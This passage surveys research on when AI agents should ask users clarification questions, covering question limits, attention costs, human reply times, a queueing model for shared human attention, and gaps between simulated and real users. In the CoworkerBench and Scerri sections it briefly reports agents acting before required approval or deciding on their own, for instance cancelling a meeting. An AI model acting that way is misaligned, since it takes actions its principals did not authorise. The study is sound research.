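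GPT-6 Astra also seems to gain little from being made to ask more. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers for different kinds of users, it normally asked a question in about a fifth to a quarter of cases. When researchers required it to ask at least one, its completion score on 152 information tasks went from 0.58 to 0.55, and its average number of steps rose from 37 to 50. On 36 tasks that involved taking an action, the score went from 0.58 to 0.47. Both drops could be due to chance, but neither score clearly improved.

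Limiting questions would make little sense for agents that ask too few of the right ones. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests phone-operating agents on requests with missing details, some of which the agent can infer from the user's history and some of which only the user knows. By default, the best agent obtained only 44% of the details it had to ask for. Adding a separate clarification phase raised that share and the success rate, but also the proportion of questions that were unnecessary.

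### Why softer methods saved less

The Columbia and Oracle team also tried telling agents in the prompt that every question takes up the user's time and attention, and that they should ask only when they couldn't proceed otherwise. On average, this cut the attention cost by 16% and lowered the reward by 2.4 points. A limit of three questions cut the attention cost by 36% and lowered the reward only slightly more, by 2.8 points.

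The agents' questions were about as efficient as before, so the instruction's main weakness was that many models hardly followed it. GPT-6 Astra's attention cost fell by about 30%, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose slightly. Sonnet 4.5 had asked a third fewer questions when Pu and colleagues described a busy user, so the wording, the task or the model can make a large difference. Developers who rely on an instruction would need to test it on the model they use.

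A hard limit can lead some agents to ask more questions, apparently because the prompt tells them how many they may ask. In the shopping tasks, where agents averaged only 1.3 questions without a limit, a limit of three raised the attention cost by 10%. Llama 4 Maverick went from 0.2 questions per task to about 0.6.

The team also adapted the rule by Dong and colleagues, but agents using it asked about as many questions as before, their attention cost rose by 4%, and their reward fell by 2 points. In a follow-up with three GPT models, the team combined the rule with a hard limit. At the same attention cost, these agents' reward was 4.6 points lower than that of agents that had the limit but chose their questions freely.

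This is weak evidence against the original method. The adapted version measured how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the user, not how much it would improve the result, and an answer can resolve a lot of uncertainty about something that doesn't matter. The agents also had to invent the list of possibilities, whereas some of the original tests supplied a fixed list of animals or diseases. Among the questions that the adapted rule approved, its estimates of their worth did not correlate with the judge's ratings.

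### Limits on research tasks

Limiting questions worked less well on research tasks. In a separate test, five of the models tried to answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The simulated user had between 2 and 20 further clues and revealed one in reply to each general request. The limits ranged from one to eight questions.

Averaged over those limits, the attention cost fell by only 15.6%, while the reward fell from 32.7 to 29.6. Agents lost about 7 points of reward for each unit of attention cost saved, compared with about 2 in customer service. At the team's example price of 3 points per unit, agents here did better without a limit.

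One likely reason is that separate clues are harder to combine in one question than a shopper's preferences, so the agent can lose useful information each time a question is refused. However, the two tests aren't directly comparable, because the limits had different ranges, every question counted in the research test, and no one checked the judge's ratings of research questions against human judgement.

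### How much the user volunteers

The customers in the main tests volunteered unusually little information. If an agent said it still needed a reservation code, the customer was supposed to ask what the agent needed, and to give the code only in answer to a direct question. The team reran some of the tests with the benchmarks' original instructions, under which customers volunteered more.

| Model and customer | Reward, no limit | Reward, limit of one | Attention cost, no limit | Attention cost, limit of one |
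|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, reserved | 78 | 58 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, original | 88 | 86 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1, reserved | 48 | 37 | 7.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1, original | 52 | 45 | 6.0 | 1.4 |

Limiting GPT-6 Astra to one question lowered its success by 20 points with reserved customers and 2.5 points with the original ones. The break-even price was about 11 points per unit with reserved customers and about 4 with the original ones. When customers volunteer more, the agent has less to ask, so a limit does less harm but also saves less attention.

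Each figure comes from only 120 runs, on 20 tasks from each of three domains. In the larger main test, the same limit with the same reserved customers lowered GPT-6 Astra's success in these domains by about 11 points, not 20. The direction of the difference is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The team notes that neither kind of customer is known to be more realistic, so anyone setting a limit would first need to know how much information their own users volunteer.

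### Does the attention cost measure effort?

The team checked its cost measure against human judgement by showing two professional annotators 120 pairs of conversations. In half the pairs, both conversations contained the same number of questions. Leaving out ties, the annotators picked the conversation with the higher attention cost as more tiring 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The margin of error puts the figure between about 65% and 85%.

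The value rating accounted for nearly all of the agreement with the annotators, matching them 74% of the time on its own. The readability rating alone matched them only 57% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. People evidently found it tiresome to read questions that weren't worth asking. The paired conversations differed little in readability, so the study provides little evidence about badly worded questions.

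The annotators also only read transcripts and never had to answer a question or return to interrupted work. All the conversations came from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4, and the team had selected equal-count pairs whose costs differed by at least half a unit. The 75% therefore supports the ranking of conversations that differ clearly in cost, but doesn't show that a question costing 2 units is twice as much trouble as one costing 1.

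The team set the weights of the two surcharges by hand before the annotators began, but the weights have little effect on the main savings. If every question counts as one unit, limits of one, two and three still save 70%, 49% and 33%. Exempting required requests matters much more. Agents with no limit made an average of 3.4 required requests per task, compared with 2.8 optional ones, and customers may not care which is which when they are asked to confirm their name, postcode and order number. Counting each required request as one unit reduces the savings to 38%, 27% and 17%.

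Other benchmarks define the cost of asking differently. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) mainly counts the tokens the assistant uses, with separate penalties for redundant or poorly grounded questions. This rewards short exchanges, but a brief question can still take a person a long time to answer.

The attention cost also excludes waiting time, because the simulated customers reply at once. If each question delayed the work by 20 minutes, as in the dinner example, cutting the average from 2.84 questions to 0.84 would save 40 minutes per task. The 7.1-point loss in reward would add only about 4 minutes per task if each failure took an hour to fix. A limit that looks barely worthwhile when answers are instant could therefore save a lot of time when they are slow.

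## How is the time a person takes to answer modelled?

Most benchmarks leave out response time, and their simulated users reply as soon as the agent asks. Some studies apply a fixed penalty to each question, others run a clock during the task, and a few mathematical models describe a person who is only sometimes free to answer. The choice of method can change what the agent should do. In the dinner example, an agent with an even chance of guessing wrong and nothing else to do while it waits should ask if the reply takes 20 minutes, but guess if it takes an hour.

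### Replies that take no time

When an agent used the question tool in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, the simulated user immediately returned the text that the researchers had deleted from the instruction. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scripts the user's replies and measures the average number of turns an agent needs to clarify a task. This measure penalizes long exchanges but ignores how long each turn takes.

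When replies are instant, asking all the questions before starting work also appears to cause no delay. That was the better method in the freelance software test by Li and colleagues. But if a real client took 20 minutes over each reply, an agent that asked ten questions one at a time would wait more than three hours before writing any code.

A fixed charge per question, like the prices in the previous section, can cover the person's effort and an average delay, but the agent can't use it to judge whether this is a good moment to ask. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models human experts who take over tasks from an AI system, therefore uses two charges. Each task sent to the experts incurs a fixed fee, and the queue incurs a running cost, to which each extra waiting task adds at least as much as the one before. The same request can add much more to the total cost when twenty tasks are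 already waiting than when the experts are idle.

### Tests with a running clock

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated smartphone whose clock keeps running while the agent thinks. In one task, the agent has to ask the user's colleagues who is ordering a cab, and order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. GPT-5, an OpenAI model that has since been replaced, had the best overall score, 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks. Gaia2 also tests whether agents ask about ambiguous requests, but mainly in a separate group of tasks, so it provides little evidence on how a slow reply affects the value of a clarification question.

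In *GPTNT* (2026), two agents cooperate to defuse a bomb in a computer game, and every token either of them generates uses up game time. A long explanation can therefore make them lose even if it is correct. The benchmark can also pause the clock while the agents generate text, which helps distinguish slow agents from agents that can't solve the puzzle.

With a real-time clock, scores depend on how fast a company's servers are. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting each of the agent's turns as 30 simulated seconds, whichever model takes it. The agent spends a working day with simulated colleagues, whose turns take no simulated time. In one task, it manages a television station's schedule and needs the sales manager's written agreement before offering an advertiser a new slot. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra made the offer too early in two of three runs.

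That failure concerns permission rather than missing information, but it could happen only because the agent had time to act before the approval came. More reasoning did little to prevent such errors. Across nine models, it cut failures to do something required by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%. The second figure is only a rough measure of patience, because holding back includes keeping secrets as well as waiting. Barres et al. also caution that their simulated coworkers may be more patient than real people.

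Two other simulators come closer to modelling office hours. In *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026), an agent plans its work week by week, decides which colleagues to contact, and uses their replies, which arrive later. In *OfficeTown* (2026), simulated professionals follow working hours and meeting schedules, and unprocessed messages stay in their inboxes. OfficeTown can slow or pause its clock when unfinished work piles up. This keeps the simulation manageable, but a backlog takes up less simulated time than it would in a real office.

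### How long people take

The simplest estimates of human reply time come from typing speed. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) adds a fixed thinking delay to the time needed to type the reply at 30 to 60 words a minute, so a ten-word answer takes 10 to 20 seconds plus the thinking delay. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) draws reading and writing speeds from probability distributions, so some simulated users are slower than others, but it also assumes the person is already looking at the screen, as *Don't Wait to Reply* does.

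When a person is elsewhere, most of the wait comes before they start typing. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) divides the time a robot stands idle into the wait for a free worker and the worker's walk to the robot. A question from a software agent involves similar steps, since the person has to become free and then refamiliarise themselves with the task before typing an answer.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports reply times from a system in daily use. For more than six months, a research group at the University of Southern California used software agents to reschedule meetings, order meals and find speakers. Users took an average of five minutes to reply at a workstation, an hour on a handheld computer, and about two days when asked whether to give a research talk. These averages come from one group more than twenty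 years ago, but the differences between them are probably still typical.

An early version of the system waited indefinitely for its user to answer, which left colleagues in a meeting room wondering whether the user was coming. The team then added a five-minute time-out, after which the agent decided for itself. With this rule, one agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another volunteered its user for a talk he didn't want to give.

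The reply times help to explain these failures. If a reply is equally likely at every moment, as the team assumed in its calculations, the same time-out has very different effects:

| Situation | Average reply time | Chance of a reply within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| User at a workstation | 5 minutes | 63% |
| User on a handheld computer | 1 hour | 8% |
| Deciding whether to give a talk | 2 days | 0.2% |

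Five minutes was a reasonable time to wait for a user at a workstation. In the other two situations, the wait nearly always timed out and the agent made the decision.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the time-out with planned sequences such as "ask, wait, postpone the meeting, then decide". They calculate the value of a sequence by adding up, over all the times at which a decision might come:

chance of a decision at that time × (quality of the decision − cost of waiting until then)

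The agent should take the decision back when it expects further waiting to lose more than the user's better judgement would gain. Suppose five colleagues are waiting in a meeting room, and the user's decision would be worth 30 minutes of their combined time more than the agent's. If the user is at a workstation, the agent can expect to wait another 5 minutes, which takes up 25 minutes of the colleagues' time, so it should keep waiting. If the user has only a handheld computer, the expected wait is 60 minutes, which takes up 300 minutes of their time, so the agent should decide.

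If a reply is equally likely at every moment and each minute of waiting costs the same, an agent that has waited five minutes without a reply faces the same choice it faced at the start. If it was right to wait then, it should keep waiting until a reply comes, however long that takes. In the research group, each minute cost more the longer people were kept waiting, so most of the best plans ended with the agent making the decision itself.

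### Four charges and a person who comes and goes

Wang and colleagues also treat the reply time as uncertain, but their agent can look for the answer itself. In each time period, the agent can search its records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait, and it can also send the person a question. The person is available in each period with probability *a* and answers at most one question per period. The question stays pending until the person answers it or the agent finds the answer and withdraws it.

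The average wait is 1/*a* periods, including the one in which the person answers. If a period lasts ten minutes and the availability probability is 0.5, the average wait is two periods, or 20 minutes, as in the dinner example. Half of the questions get an answer in the first period, but 6% are still unanswered after four.

The model has four charges:

| Charge | Symbol | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
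| Delay | *w* | Each period in which the task is unfinished |
| Search | *c* | Each search |
| Notification | *κ* | When the agent sends a question |
| Answer | *η* | When the person answers |

The best plan has the lowest expected total. A question that the agent withdraws in time incurs only the notification charge.

### When to stop searching

As in the earlier example of searching old emails, each failure lowers the chance that another search will succeed. If *p* is the initial chance that the records contain the answer, and *α* is the chance that one search finds an answer that is there, then after *k* failures the next search succeeds with probability

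*q(k)* = *pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* ÷ [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*]

The numerator is the chance that the answer is there, the first *k* searches miss it, and the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that the first *k* searches fail, whether or not the answer is there.

Suppose the agent has no other work, its question is pending, and the person is away. A successful search would save the charge for answering and an average of 1/*a* further periods of delay. The agent should therefore search again if

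*q(k)* × (*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*

Wang and colleagues give an example in which *p* is 0.6, *α* is 0.5, *a* is 0.5 and a search costs 0.1. An answer and each period of delay cost 1 each, so a successful search saves 1 + 1/0.5 = 3.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next succeeds | Expected saving | Search again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.90 | Yes |
| 1 | 21% | 0.64 | Yes |
| 2 | 14% | 0.41 | Yes |
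| 3 | 8% | 0.24 | Yes |
| 4 | 4% | 0.13 | Yes |
| 5 | 2% | 0.07 | No |

The agent stops after five failures, when the chance that the answer is in the records has fallen from 60% to under 5%. If the person is much harder to reach, with an availability probability of 0.1, a successful search saves 11 instead of 3, but the agent should allow only two more failures before stopping, for a total of seven.

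The notification charge doesn't appear in this rule because the agent has already incurred it, but it does affect when the agent should ask. With a charge of up to 1.5, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. With a charge of 3 it should ask after one failure, with 8 after three, and with 60 after six. At a charge of 60, the agent searches longer before asking than it would while waiting for a reply, because finding the answer also means it doesn't have to interrupt anyone.

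### Why other work can justify an earlier question

Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can give an agent more reason to ask. Searching takes time the agent could have spent on that work, whereas the person can answer while the agent works. An agent with nothing else to do loses no work by searching first.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records and that one search will settle the matter. The person is available half the time, a search costs 0.1, and the other charges are all 1. Working through the possible outcomes gives these expected costs:

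| Other work left | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If an agent with no other work searches before asking, the first period and the search cost 1.1. Half the time the search finds nothing, and the notification, an average delay of two periods, and the answer add 4. The expected total is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.10, which is less than the cost of asking immediately. If the agent has one period of other work, asking first costs slightly less, because the person answers while the agent works or, if the person is away, the agent searches.

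The change in strategy saves only 0.05, about 1% of the cost, but raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. If an answer cost 1.2 instead of 1, the saving would disappear. A developer who slightly underestimates the effort of answering could therefore build an agent that asks far too often.

The effect on the person also occurs beyond this example. When the agent could search repeatedly, an extra period of work raised the expected number of answers under the best strategy in at least 88% of the settings Wang and colleagues tried.

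### What withdrawal changes

Asking first costs less in this example only because the agent can keep searching after it asks and can withdraw its question. In some products, the agent stops searching once it has asked. Asking first would then cost 4.00 instead of 3.55, so the agent should search first, which costs 3.60.

Allowing withdrawal lowers the cost of the best strategy from 3.60 to 3.55. The cost of delay falls by 0.75 and that of searching by 0.05, but the cost of notifications rises by 0.50 and that of answers by 0.25. Letting the agent withdraw questions makes more work for the person here, because the agent has less reason to hold a question back.

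When agents could search repeatedly, withdrawal lowered the cost in every setting, by 2–7% on average. In 19–40% of settings it also raised the number of answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the frequency of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses human attention. Their conclusion is right if the charges reflect what people mind. A company that mainly wants to avoid overloading its staff might reasonably prefer the plan with fewer answers, even if the work takes longer.

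### Several agents waiting for one person

When one person oversees several agents, the wait also depends on how many questions are ahead in the queue. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates a team in which agents' requests for help arrive at random, in proportion to the work they complete, and become more frequent as code quality declines. The queue at the end of each work cycle is the old queue plus new requests, minus those people have handled. If agents raise 12 requests per cycle and people can handle 10, the queue grows by 2 each cycle and reaches 20 after ten. Adding agents gets more work done but makes the queue grow faster.

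*Queue & AI* (2026) shows that reducing the average time people spend on a task doesn't always shorten the queue. Suppose a task reaches a reviewer every 15 minutes on average, at random times, and takes 10 minutes. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 10 minutes. AI then reduces nine tasks in ten to a 4-minute check, but the tenth takes 55 minutes because the reviewer has to repair a mistake. The average task now takes about 9 minutes, but the average wait rises to 27 because each long repair delays the tasks behind it. Agents' questions could have the same effect if a few of them take much longer to answer than the rest.

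Wang and colleagues put a price on this congestion. The pairwise price of attention is the extra cost two tasks incur because they share one person instead of having one each. If neither agent can do any more without an answer, one of them has to wait an additional 1/*a* periods on average. The more urgent task should go first, so

pairwise price = smaller delay charge ÷ *a*

Suppose two tasks have delay charges of 4 and 1, and the person is available with probability 0.5. If the person answers the task with the higher charge first, the extra delay adds a charge of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. In the reverse order, it adds 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8.

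The total cost rises quickly with the number of agents because every pair of stalled agents adds to it. Ten stalled agents form 45 pairs. With delay charges of 1 and the same availability, sharing the person adds 90 to the total cost and raises the average wait from 2 periods to 11. If each period lasts ten minutes, the average wait rises from 20 minutes to almost two hours.

### Which question should the person answer first?

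Answering the most urgent question first is best when only the person can provide the answers. It can be wrong when an agent might find its own answer in the meantime. Wang and colleagues give an example with a person who is always available and three agents that have no other work:

| Task | Delay charge per period | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
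| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 against 6.14 for starting with B. When C joins them, the person should answer B first, for a cost of 7.36 against 7.65. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. If the person answers B first, A will probably find its own answer, and the person can answer C next.

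Nothing about A or B has changed, so no score based on each task alone can always put the questions in the best order. A simple ranking by such a score would usually be good enough, though. In 3,942 random sets of three tasks, adding the third reversed the order of the other two in only 2.0% and changed the best immediate decision in 0.8%.

### How much coordination saves

Calculating the best plan exactly becomes impractical beyond a handful of tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy, in which a central controller decides for all the agents. The controller estimates the future cost of a set of tasks by adding the cost of each task alone to the pairwise prices. In each period, it chooses the combination of questions, searches and work with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future cost. The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack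 information. When only the person can provide the missing information, the policy's cost is at most twice the optimum.

The team compared the policy with simpler ones on 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks:

| Policy | Average cost above optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | 1.9% |
| Each agent plans as if it had its own person | 1.2% | 21% |
| Always ask, most urgent question first | 31% | 236% |
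| Search once, then ask | 43% | 138% |
| Always ask, in random order | 59% | 331% |

The pairwise policy's average cost was 18–31% lower than that of the three standard rules at the bottom of the table. Most of that saving comes from sensibly weighing search against asking, which agents can do without coordinating. Including a cost for the shared attention saved only another 1.1%. The value of including it grew with the number of agents, from 2% with four tasks to 12% with 48.

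How well a standard rule performs depends on how easy the person is to reach. Always asking the most urgent question did only 6% worse than the optimum when the person was always available, but 60% worse when the person was available in one period out of four. Searching once before asking, by contrast, did worst when the person was always available, at about 56% worse than the optimum, because it delayed questions the person could have answered at once. Benchmarks with instant replies can therefore make a policy look nearly ideal even if it would waste a lot of time in an office.

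The penalties for interruptions in these cases are low. A notification has a penalty of 0.1 and an answer 0.5, compared with 1 for a period of delay on a task of ordinary urgency. If periods last ten minutes and all minutes count equally, the interruption is equivalent to one minute of delay and the answer to five. A developer who needs 10–15 minutes to get back into a bug fix loses at least ten times as much time to the interruption as this penalty assumes. A realistic penalty would probably make the rules that always ask score even worse.

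### A test with real models

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carry out the tasks. Each agent had four suppliers and had to choose the cheapest one that could deliver in time, but it did not know the maximum delivery time. It could extract prices and calculate costs without that limit. A search returned six documents, including outdated versions and drafts, and these contained the binding requirement only if the search succeeded. A scripted person gave the correct answer whenever that person was available.

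The table shows the average cost for four tasks, based on ten sets per row:

| Availability | Search cost | Pairwise policy | Each agent plans alone | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The pairwise policy had the lowest cost in every row, tying with two others in one. Coordination made a clear difference only when the person's time was scarce and searching had a high cost. In that case, an agent planning alone never searched, because the benefit to its own task was smaller than the cost of the search. The pairwise policy made 3.6 searches per set and asked 3.0 questions instead of 4.0, because each successful search also freed the person to answer another agent.

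The average saving over agents planning alone was 11% in that setting, but it varied so much between sets that ten sets are too few to rule out chance. The team's calculations, which predict a saving of about 9%, are stronger evidence. The person's availability mattered far more than the choice between good policies. When searches had a high cost, even the pairwise policy's total cost was three times as high when the person was available a quarter of the time as when they were always available.

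The policy decided when to ask, and the models read documents, calculated costs and chose suppliers without error. The test therefore shows that the coordination works with agents that have to read documents to learn whether a search has succeeded. It doesn't show that a model would recognize the missing requirement or time its own questions well.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

In practice, using the policy requires estimating how likely the records are to contain an answer, how reliable a search is, and how often the person is available. Wang and colleagues tested the policy with wrong estimates on 144 of their cases. Its average cost rose from 0.1% above the optimum to at most 0.7%, and its worst case from 2% to 10%. Moderate errors are therefore tolerable on average, but underestimating availability did the most damage and made the policy slightly worse than agents planning alone.

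The model also assumes that every answer is correct and that the agent uses it correctly. Agents in the benchmarks described earlier sometimes ignored or misused what the user told them. If one answer in ten led to a wrong result that took 60 minutes to fix, that would add an average of 6 minutes to every question, twice the 3 minutes spent answering in the dinner example. Searches can also go wrong, for instance by returning an outdated rule. The agents in the supplier test avoided this, but their instructions specified which documents were binding.

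An agent in the model also can't act on a guess. It must find the information or get it from the person, however small the risk of being wrong. Researchers can therefore use the model to compare ways of getting an answer, but not to measure the deference penalty against an agent that guesses. Wang and colleagues suggest that future research extend the model to include guessing, with the risk of having to redo work.

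Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that a person's availability in one period is unrelated to their availability in the next. People tend to check in for a while and then go away. Suppose someone is available half the time. With ten-minute periods, the model predicts that a question sent at a random time waits 20 minutes on average. If the person is instead available every other hour, the average wait is about 28 minutes, and if they alternate between four hours available and four hours away, it is 73 minutes.

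In the model, an agent that has waited an hour expects the remaining wait to be as long as it expected at the start. But an hour without a reply from a real person suggests that they have left, and that the agent should search further or rearrange its work. With a computer, a long wait usually means that less time remains. *Learning to Wait* (2025) models background commands as a series of stages, so a command that has run for a long time is probably close to finishing. An agent that learned how long to wait from slow software might wait too long for people.

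Finally, the model assumes that neither the person nor the agent loses track of the task. An answer takes the same time whether the person has just been thinking about the task or last saw it yesterday, and the agent resumes without having to catch up. The model also counts the full time for each question, even if the person answers several in one sitting. Suppose a person needs 12 minutes to recover from each interruption and 3 minutes to give each answer. Four questions answered separately then take 60 minutes of the person's time, but four answered together take only 24. For someone who needs time to get back to other work, it may be better to let questions collect until the next check-in, even though some agents will wait longer.

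## Do the measurements hold for real people and deployed agents?

Nearly all the results so far come from tests in which a language model plays the user and never has to decide whether the finished work is good enough to use. A few recent studies use real people instead, and companies that sell agents have begun to publish figures on how customers use them.

### What people leave out

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real users on the same tasks. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing delivery vans or rostering nurses. The agent gets a request and incomplete records, while an "operator" knows several facts that the records lack, such as that one vehicle must be back at the depot by 10:00 instead of 11:40. The agent can ask about these facts before it submits a plan, but the operator answers only questions about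 a specific object, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent may revise it up to twice.

Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. The team ran the same tasks with an uncalibrated simulated user, a language model that had only the hidden facts and the answering rules. People wrote shorter replies, averaging 24 characters compared with the simulated user's 35. The biggest difference was in replies to a wrong plan. In 43% of these, people rejected the plan or hinted at a problem without stating the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% for the simulated user.

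People were not less informative in general, since they disclosed 1.36 hidden facts per reply and the simulated user 1.24. This may be why the agent's first plan failed less often with people:

| Plans that could not be carried out | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|
| First plan | 48.5% | 32.9% |
| Final plan, after any revisions | 6.1% | 7.6% |

An over-helpful simulated user can therefore bias the result in either direction, depending on whether the first or the final plan is scored. Here it made the first plan look worse and the final plan look slightly better, because the simulated user usually told the agent what to fix when it rejected a plan. Between the first and final plans, the share of unworkable plans fell by 42 percentage points with the simulated user and by 25 with people. However, the final plans' results with the simulated user and with people differed by only about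 one session in 79, which could easily be chance.

The participants were not professional dispatchers or ward managers, so the app listed the hidden facts for them, checked whether each plan would work, and offered hints about what a question referred to. Professionals would need less help but would also have other work to do, so the 43% figure may not apply in a workplace.

### Calibrating the simulated user

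Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build a more realistic simulated user, CalOp. For each reply, a program first draws a type of behaviour at random, at the rates observed in people. This sets, for example, whether the simulated user corrects a wrong plan or merely rejects it, how many facts it discloses, and how long the reply is. A language model then picks the facts the agent's question is about, and a second call to the model writes the reply, imitating real replies from other tasks.

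CalOp withheld the correcting fact after 48% of wrong plans, close to the human rate. On 11 measures of how people reply, CalOp differed from people about half as much, on average, as the uncalibrated user did. The final plans were also similar. On a scale where 0 is the best possible plan and 1 is a plan that can't be carried out, the average loss was 0.117 with people, 0.100 with CalOp and 0.085 with the uncalibrated user, though the margins of error overlap.

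But the benchmark's main score is the loss of the first plan, and the comparison with people did not cover first plans made with CalOp. In a later test with the same agent, 16 of 24 first plans (67%) were unworkable with CalOp and 14 (58%) with the uncalibrated user, compared with 33% in the earlier test with people. The later test had two more tasks, a different solver and stricter enforcement of the answering rules, which probably explain some of the gap. Even so, calibration has not been shown to make the first-plan scores more realistic, and those scores may be too pessimistic.

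### Do agents ask about the facts that matter?

Planning tasks have an advantage over most benchmarks: a solver can calculate exactly what each fact is worth. Tang and colleagues define the regret of a hidden fact as

regret = min over all plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't)

Regret is the amount the safest plan can still lose when the agent doesn't know whether a fact is true. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. The best recipe stays the same, so the regret is zero and a question about the price would be wasted. The true price of maltose does change the recipe, and its regret is 0.093, so an agent that doesn't ask about it risks losing about 9% of the best profit.

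Ask2Decide includes "twins", facts that sound as important as the relevant ones but cause zero regret if the agent doesn't learn them. An agent that asks about everything learns twins and relevant facts at the same rate. The table shows the results for four models on all 43 tasks, with CalOp as the user.

| Model (November 2026) | Questions per task | Loss with all facts given | Loss of first plan when asking | Loss of final plan | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
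|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 3% | 0% |

On 58% of tasks, even GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four models, submitted a first plan that could not be carried out. It learned relevant facts only a little more often than twins. On 17 of the larger tasks, it asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. Asking more questions would not have helped much unless the model had first worked out which facts could change the plan.

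The study has no condition without questions, but GLM-5.3 Flash asked so few that its loss of 0.98 is a rough estimate of the loss from guessing. Against that baseline, GPT-6.1 Sol's questions recovered about 40% of the loss, similar to the share Claude Opus 4.6 recovered on HiL-Bench's database tasks. The 40% figure is crude because GPT-6.1 Sol might guess better than GLM. The final plan is a poor test of asking because a model can also improve its plan after rejections. GLM's loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections, although it had asked almost nothing.

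### How far a simulated user can inflate the benefit

A larger comparison gives clearer evidence that simulated users inflate scores. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, reaching up to 77.8%. These models tended to give names, order numbers and dates all at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

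Unrealistic help from a simulated user inflates the recovered share, because it raises the score with asking but not the no-ask score, which involves no user. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 recovered 31 of the 53 points it lost to missing information, or 58%. If real people had lowered its score with asking by 14 points, the largest difference that Zhou and colleagues found, it would have recovered only 17 points, or 32%. The true correction is probably smaller, since the simulated user in that test answered only what the agent asked and had less opportunity to volunteer details.

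*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers can both understate and overstate how often an agent succeeds with real people. The study used 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, chosen by how often GPT-4o had succeeded with a simulated customer. With participants in the United States, GPT-4o succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had failed all five times in simulation, and 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Chance explains part of the first difference, because tasks chosen for five failures in a row will usually go better on another try. Chance is a less likely explanation for the second difference.

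The same researchers found that replacing the model that played the customer could change the agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points. With human customers, the agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulator calibrated on one group may therefore misrepresent another.

Some simulated users make questions look less useful than they are. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted it. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated people said 2025 or 2026, although the website only had data for 2024. The agent failed every time, but it had succeeded on the original request when it didn't ask. Poor answers can also spoil training. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) used simulated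 answers to teach a model when to ask. With GPT-4o as the user, the model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests, but with a much smaller model as the user, it did so on only 46%.

Developers usually check whether simulated replies are correct or plausible, which would not reveal most of these problems. For *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use software tools, reviewers judged whether a person would have replied similarly and rejected only 4 of 312 replies. They did not compare the replies with ones written by real people. The uncalibrated user in Ask2Decide gave no wrong answers in a similar check, but still behaved quite unlike people after a wrong plan.

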